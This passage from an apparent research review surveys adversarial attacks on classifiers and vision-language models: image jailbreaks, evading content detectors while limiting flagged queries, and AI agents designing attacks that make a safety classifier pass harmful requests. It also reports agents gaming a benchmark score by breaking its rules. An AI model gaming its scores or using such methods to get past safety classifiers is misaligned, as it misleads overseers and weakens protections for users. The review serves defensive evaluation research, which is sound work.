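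AutoAttack, a standard white-box test, still succeeded against the defended model 44% of the time. The Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, succeeded 16% of the time, more than any attack that used one. The attacks that used ordinary surrogates targeted weaknesses that adversarial training had mostly removed.

Djilani and colleagues then replaced or supplemented the surrogates with adversarially trained ones. The table gives success rates for BASES and for GHOST, a transfer attack. Swin-L is one of the most robust public ImageNet classifiers.

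| Target | Surrogates | GHOST | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 49% | 81% |
| Undefended ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained | 18% | 18% |
| Defended Swin-L | Ordinary | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Defended Swin-L | Adversarially trained | 8.2% | 12.6% |

An attacker therefore has to guess how the target's developers trained it, and a wrong guess in either direction weakens the attack. With the right guess, BASES reached about half of AutoAttack's 26% success rate on Swin-L. This was partly luck, because one of its surrogates was Swin-B, a smaller model of the same design with the same defence. There may be no public model this similar to a company's private one.

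The results also show that a failed transfer attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. Someone who tested Swin-L only with ordinary surrogates would have measured an attack success rate of about 1% and might have thought the model nearly invulnerable.

### Pictures that would not transfer

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts pictures. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used gradients to compute pictures that make such models answer harmful requests. They tested more than 40 models with public parameters. Each picture worked on the model it was computed for, usually across many requests, and took fewer than 500 gradient steps to find. The pictures had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or the same language model. A picture computed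 against eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer only between near-copies. When two models started from identical parameters and had overlapping training data, the picture raised the target's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was computed for. Extra training of the target weakened the effect. A picture computed against eight near-copies together worked almost as well as one computed against the target itself, except when the target's training had an additional stage. Few outsiders would have eight near-copies of a company's model. The researchers claim only that a serious effort mostly failed to find transferable pictures, not that none exist.

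Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. Suppose that one network computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of H internal activations and w is a list of weights. A second network computes exactly the same outputs, but its activations are Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw, for some invertible matrix Q. Any change to the input x affects both networks equally. A change δ to the activations shifts the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by

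w · (Qδ).

If Q is a random rotation, the second shift is equally likely to be in the right or wrong direction. With 4,096 activations, the best attack of a given Euclidean size on the first network has, on average, about 1.2% as much effect on the second, ignoring direction.

Images are inputs, so on a strict reading the theorem predicts that image attacks should transfer. Gupta and colleagues argue that in these models they behave more like changes to activations. The language model receives only the numbers that an image encoder and a connecting network produce from the pixels, and two separately trained connectors can represent the same image differently. This fits the finding that sharing an encoder or a language model was not enough for attacks to transfer. It also fits an experiment with text, an input that all the models share, in which nonsense suffixes computed on two vision-language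 models worked on others up to 100% of the time, though they failed completely on some.

### Results on commercial services

Commercial services add obstacles outside the model. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, argue that papers overstate how well attacks work on cloud services, because researchers test them on local models and overlook how a service handles pictures. An earlier version, *Distributed Black-box Attack* (2022), reports that some published attacks altered a picture after shrinking it to the model's input size, a size an outsider wouldn't know. Some ignored JPEG compression, and one sent pixel values outside the 0–255 range, which a real service would reject.

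Wu and colleagues set up a cloud service running standard public classifiers and limited each attack to 1,000 queries per image. The Square Attack and a gradient-estimation attack did worse against the service than against local models, while SimBA succeeded only about 5% of the time in either setting. Because the service used standard models, most of the drop probably came from how it processed images.

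These were pure query attacks, and transfer attacks may be more robust. When Niu and colleagues tested their attack on nine classifiers, JPEG compression lowered its average success rate only from 82% to 79%. This may be because a query attack needs accurate feedback on many tiny changes, while a transferred image only has to survive compression once.

For years, papers have reported high success rates for transfer attacks on real services. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) reported a success rate of more than 90% on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, with two queries per image. Niu and colleagues reduced the share of correct labels from 60% to 16% on four Chinese cloud services, and from 79% to 48% on five multimodal models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

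These results conflict with the failures less than they seem to, because the attacks were tested on different goals. BASES counted any change in the top label as a success. Google's service has tens of thousands of labels, so a change from "dog" to "mammal" would count. With three surrogates, the attack by Niu and colleagues made six unfamiliar classifiers give some wrong label 89% to 98% of the time, but a chosen wrong label only 8% to 25% of the time. Their budget was also four times the one in *RobustBlack*. But a larger budget doesn't explain everything, since Djilani and colleagues raised it and found that most attacks still did badly against adversarially trained models.

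Attacks on captions fall in between. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports success rates of about 67% on GPT-4o and 68% on Claude 3.5, counting an attack as successful if the model's caption no longer matches the picture closely enough. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) set a harder goal. Their attack makes one picture look like another to three versions of CLIP, a public image encoder, and filters out the fine-grained parts of the gradient, which tend to be specific to the surrogate. They tested it on 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and on Opus 4.6 it beat the best earlier attack by 12.3 percentage points. An attempt succeeded if GPT-4o rated the target's captions for the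 altered picture and the imitated picture as more than 0.5 similar, on a scale up to 1, so a caption could pass while getting many details wrong.

To produce a false caption, an attack only has to make the target misidentify what the picture shows. The pictures that Schaeffer and colleagues computed had to make the language model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and each picture had to work for many requests. Image encoders trained on similar data probably make similar mistakes, but how a picture affects a language model's refusals seems to depend on details of that model's training.

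Even misperception transfers less well to an unfamiliar encoder. In a preliminary test, *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* found that the same pictures fooled a CLIP encoder 82% of the time but three other encoders only 39% to 52% of the time. Companies seldom disclose which encoder a commercial model uses, so an attacker who relies on CLIP is assuming that the target's encoder resembles it.

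## Measuring what attacks cost, and lowering the cost with AI agents

An attack that fails with 100 queries may succeed with 10,000, so whether a defence seems to work often depends on the query limit the researcher chose. Some researchers therefore plot an attack's success rate against the resources it uses and let readers apply their own limits. The same curve can then apply to both a hobbyist and a criminal gang, provided they have the same access to the model. The curve covers only known attacks, and a better attack could reach the same success rate with fewer resources.

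### Units of cost

Researchers measure cost in several units, each of which leaves something out.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Inputs sent to the target | The attacker's own computation |
| Running time | Hours from start to finish | Differences in hardware |
| Floating-point operations | Arithmetic needed to compute the attack | Fees, and the risk of being caught |
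| Money | Anything with a price | Costs that are hard to price, such as the risk of prison |
| Design effort | Work needed to devise the method | The cost of running it |

Boreiko and colleagues plotted the success of five text attacks against the number of floating-point operations used, which doesn't depend on the computer's speed. They replaced the BEAST attack's usual one-minute limit because the amount of computation done in a minute varies by machine. In their tests, the random search attack PRS had the highest success rate of the five and used the least computation.

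Measuring an attack's cost in money makes it directly comparable with the attacker's gains. Anthropic tested AI agents in simulation on 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The agents found two previously unknown flaws and wrote exploits worth $3,694. One of the agents, GPT-5, did this for $3,476, leaving a profit of $218 that a modest rise in the price of using the model would have turned into a loss. These attacks were on ordinary software, not machine learning models, but they show how thin an attacker's margin can be.

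### Queries that get an attacker banned

Counting queries treats them all as equally costly. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is wrong for systems that look for bad content. A social network will accept thousands of holiday photographs from one user, but it may suspend an account after a few forbidden pictures. They therefore define the cost of an attack as

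Q × c₀ + F × c₁,

where Q is the total number of queries, F is the number that the classifier flags as bad, c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c₁ is the extra cost of a flagged one.

Existing label-only attacks do badly by this measure, because the classifier flags at least half of their queries. They use many of these queries to find the point where the label changes on a line between a harmless picture and the forbidden one. If the attacker divides the line into 10,000 steps, a binary search takes about 14 queries, and roughly seven get flagged. Moving one step at a time from the harmless end could take 10,000 queries, but only the last would be flagged. As a compromise, the attacker can take steps 100 times as large until a query gets flagged, then go back one large step and continue in small ones. This takes at most about 200 queries, and two get flagged. The paper's title refers to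 a puzzle with the same solution, in which someone has only a few eggs to find the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking.

Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt several attacks around the one-step-at-a-time search. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to reach the same small Euclidean change on ImageNet, where the researchers treated a picture's original label as the "bad" one. The figures for the rebuilt attacks were calculated from the ratios the paper reports.

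| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, original | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| HopSkipJump, original | 1,752 | 953 |
| OPT, rebuilt | about 1.7 million | 686 |
| HopSkipJump, rebuilt | about 1.1 million | about 610 |

OPT, one of the earliest label-only attacks, needs more than five times as many queries as HopSkipJump, but the rebuilt OPT gets fewer queries flagged than the original HopSkipJump. Rebuilding helps OPT so much because 98% of its queries measure distances to the boundary, and the new search measures each distance with a single flagged query. Only 7% of HopSkipJump's queries measure distances, so the rebuilt HopSkipJump uses OPT's method of estimating the boundary's direction.

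Which attack costs least depends on the ratio of c₁ to c₀. The figures in the table imply that the rebuilt HopSkipJump costs less than the original only if a flagged query costs at least 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated the real ratio from published rules. Meta restricts an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, while users can upload 1,000 photographs to a single album. The researchers put the ratio between 1,000 and 10,000, a range that includes 3,300, so it is unclear whether the rebuilt attack would be worth using.

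The results were more clear-cut for RayS, an attack that limits the largest change to any pixel value. The researchers tested it on a commercial detector of sexual images, allowing changes large enough to notice. The original attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, and the rebuilt one needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. Under a rule like Meta's, the rebuilt attack would need 12 accounts instead of 25. On ImageNet, one version of the rebuilt attack made 44% fewer flagged queries and 8% fewer unflagged ones, so designing for the more realistic measure also improved the attack by the old one.

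Eykholt and colleagues call this work a promising first step, but point out that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. A transfer attack avoids this problem because it sends no test queries, but it succeeds less often. Attacks that can see the model's scores usually start from the forbidden picture, so nearly every query is flagged until they succeed. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) adapts the boundary search and the gradient estimate to any ratio between the costs of flagged and unflagged queries, so an attacker can minimise the total cost instead of only the number of flagged queries.

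### When a business should pay for robustness

Defenders have costs as well. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, model the choice between an ordinary classifier and one trained to resist attacks. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost through robust training, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs the business cₙ and a successful attack costs it cₐ. The model assumes that every attack fools the ordinary classifier, and that the robust one gets attacked inputs wrong no more often than normal inputs. Leaving aside the cost of training, robustness then pays if

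cₐ p (A − z) > cₙ (1 − p) z.

The left side is the saving from attacks that no longer work, and the right side is the cost of the extra errors on normal inputs. If the two kinds of error cost the same, the condition reduces to z < Ap. If the original model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate, a drop of less than one percentage point.

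The answer changes if a successful attack costs the defender much more than an ordinary error. In Raff and colleagues' example of a fraudulent loan, the attacker may have moved the money out of reach, whereas an honest borrower who got a loan by mistake may return it. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error and the other numbers stay the same, a robust model is worth using at any accuracy above about 47%.

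Robust training also costs more. Suppose the robust model is 94.5% accurate and every error costs $1. The model then saves 0.45 cents per prediction, so the business needs about 220 million predictions to recover an extra training cost of $1 million. Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. That estimate may be too high for some image classifiers. For example, robust training with thermometer encoding used seven attack steps, which means about eight passes through the model for each picture instead of one.

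Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models. They recommend other measures first, such as restricting who can submit inputs, retraining the model every few months and checking a random sample of its predictions by hand. In the documented cases they reviewed, robust training was most useful when attackers had already stolen data or when customers received a copy of the model, as they do with antivirus software.

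Their assumption about robust models is generous, since Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 classifier was only 47% accurate under attack. A more accurate assumption would make robustness even less attractive. But the model treats p as fixed, while real attackers look for easy targets, so p may rise for a company that leaves its classifier undefended. The authors also rely on their judgement of which attacks are likely. They rate poisoning as unrealistic for the average company, but an outsider could have bought control of 0.01% of a large image dataset for less than $60 a year.

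### A day of computing time

Researchers dispute how much computation a threat model should allow. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker artificially, for example to a few thousand steps. They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more secure than an equally robust one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues likewise wanted to find out whether defences work, not how hard they are to break. They accept that the computation an attack requires can protect a system, as it does in encryption, but they do not count a defence as secure in this sense if a GPU cluster can break it in 24 hours.

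Researchers who model costs, including Raff and colleagues and Apruzzese and colleagues, reply that real attackers stop when an attack costs more than it brings in. Let S(c) be the success rate that an attacker can reach by spending c on each target, V the gain from one success, N the number of targets and D the cost of designing the attack. The attacker's expected profit is

N × (V × S(c) − c) − D.

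Athalye et al. and Nasr et al. ask how high S(c) rises when c is as large as any attacker could afford. The cost modellers ask whether any c makes the attack profitable. Suppose an attack always succeeds against two spam filters, but costs $0.10 per message against one and $100 against the other. Neither filter is secure by the first standard. But a spammer who earns $1 per message would attack only the first filter, so its owner has a good reason to switch to the second.

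Both answers are right for their own purposes, but the answer about profit can go out of date sooner because computing gets cheaper and researchers find better attacks. The cost per victim is also tiny if one day of computing produces a piece of text that works on thousands of users. A limit on queries can last longer because the company can enforce it, while it can't control what attackers compute on their own machines.

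Attacks that take a lot of computation also make evaluation harder. Boreiko and colleagues could have built their filter from the language model under attack, but an attacker would then have had to run that model on every candidate text. They worried that this would create "obfuscated security", in which a defence looks strong only because testing it takes so much computation. Their simple word-pair filter takes little enough computation that researchers can test strong attacks.

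### Agents that attack published defences

The profit formula separates the cost of running an attack from D, the cost of designing it. D can be the main cost for a researcher who needs a new attack for every defence. AI agents that write and run their own code could reduce D.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents do this work on defences for image classifiers. The agent receives a defence's source code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images within a perturbation budget. A program then runs the defended classifier on them and counts the errors. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 from a course that teaches people to evaluate defences. The course versions also implement published defences, but were rewritten to be easy to analyse.

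| Attacker | Course defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models broke almost the same number of course defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research ones. A test that used only tidy code would have missed most of this difference. These scores are from July 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then, so current ones would probably do better.

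The March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports the stages at which agents failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent tested on the research defences at that time, got 31 of the 51 running in a standard form. It obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and made a many-step attack work on 11. It therefore failed on more than half of the defences before it had a gradient to use. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version lacks.

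People had already done some of the hardest work, which was getting the defences' code to run. The researchers started with 211 suitable papers that had public code, but most of the code would not run even after several hours of effort, and they ended up with defences from 46 papers. An agent that had to start from the papers alone would also face these problems.

The failed attempts cost little. Using the language models cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so even the most expensive agent could try all 75 for about $280. At that price it is worth trying an agent first, even if it usually fails, and saving people's time for the defences it can't break.

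### Agents that design attack algorithms

An agent can also improve the general method. *Claudini*, published in March 2026, used agents to try to improve the algorithms for white-box attacks on language models. These algorithms, such as GCG, search for a short string of tokens that makes the model produce a chosen output. The agents began with more than 30 published algorithms and their results. In each round, an agent proposed a new algorithm, wrote the code, ran it within a fixed budget of floating-point operations, and used the score to plan the next version.

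The researchers tested the finished algorithms on two models. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, and the attack had to make it label harmful requests as safe. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a model trained to resist prompt injection, and the attack had to make it print a particular word.

| Target | Best existing algorithm | Best algorithm from an agent |
|---|---|---|
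| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 48% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 82% | 100% |

The first row comes from 40 requests and the second from 50. The agents had not used any of these requests while designing the algorithms. Each attack on the safeguard model could use up to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 50 minutes on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ per second. A second, independent run of the agent reached 75% on the same model with a rather different algorithm, so the improvement was not just luck.

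Most of the agents' progress came from combining parts of existing algorithms and adjusting their settings. Their few original ideas were mainly ways to escape when a search got stuck. Adjusting the settings was not enough by itself. In the SecAlign comparison, the agents' algorithms did better than existing ones that the researchers had already tuned with standard software. The agents also depended heavily on earlier human work. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a lowest loss of 0.12 when it started with the whole library of algorithms, but 2.12 when it started with only GCG and an internet connection.

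*Claudini* argues that a claim about a defence is credible only if the defence has survived attacks designed by agents like these. Using agents this way would partly address Schwinn and colleagues' worry that outsiders lack the time to keep breaking defences for language models. It doesn't make the attacker more realistic, however, because the algorithms the agents designed need the target's gradients.

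### Goals that a computer cannot score

Both projects rely on a score that a computer can calculate. *AutoAdvExBench* counts misclassified pictures, and *Claudini* measures how likely the model is to produce a particular string. An agent can therefore test many ideas without a person checking whether each one worked.

The agents needed supervision even with these simple scores. During *Claudini*'s first run against the safeguard model, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions and began to game the score. It used longer strings than the rules allowed and started each search from the best result of the previous one. Its score on the training example improved greatly, but the attacks did no better on new requests. In another experiment, GPT-5.5 had to make a model output a random string and found that it could simply put that string in the input. The researchers caught these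 tricks because they knew what a legitimate algorithm should do and had held out other examples for testing.

Researchers can sometimes still score attacks under a more realistic threat model. If the attacker loses access to gradients, a researcher can still count successes and flagged queries on a local copy of a similar model. An agent could therefore try to design attacks that minimise the cost defined by Debenedetti and colleagues, without access to the real target during design. The agents in *Claudini* developed their winning algorithms for Meta-SecAlign on three smaller, unrelated models, using random target strings. The algorithms carried over to Meta-SecAlign but needed full access to it to compute each attack. An algorithm designed for label-only access would need only the target model's replies.

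Attacks are harder to automate when no program can reliably score the result, such as whether an answer is harmful or a sticker looks innocent. An agent that games an exact score would probably also game a language model acting as judge, which is why Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. Suppose an agent designs 100 algorithms, each algorithm produces 40 answers, and a person needs five minutes to judge each answer. The agent would save the work of designing the attack but add more than 330 hours of checking, or about two months of full-time work.
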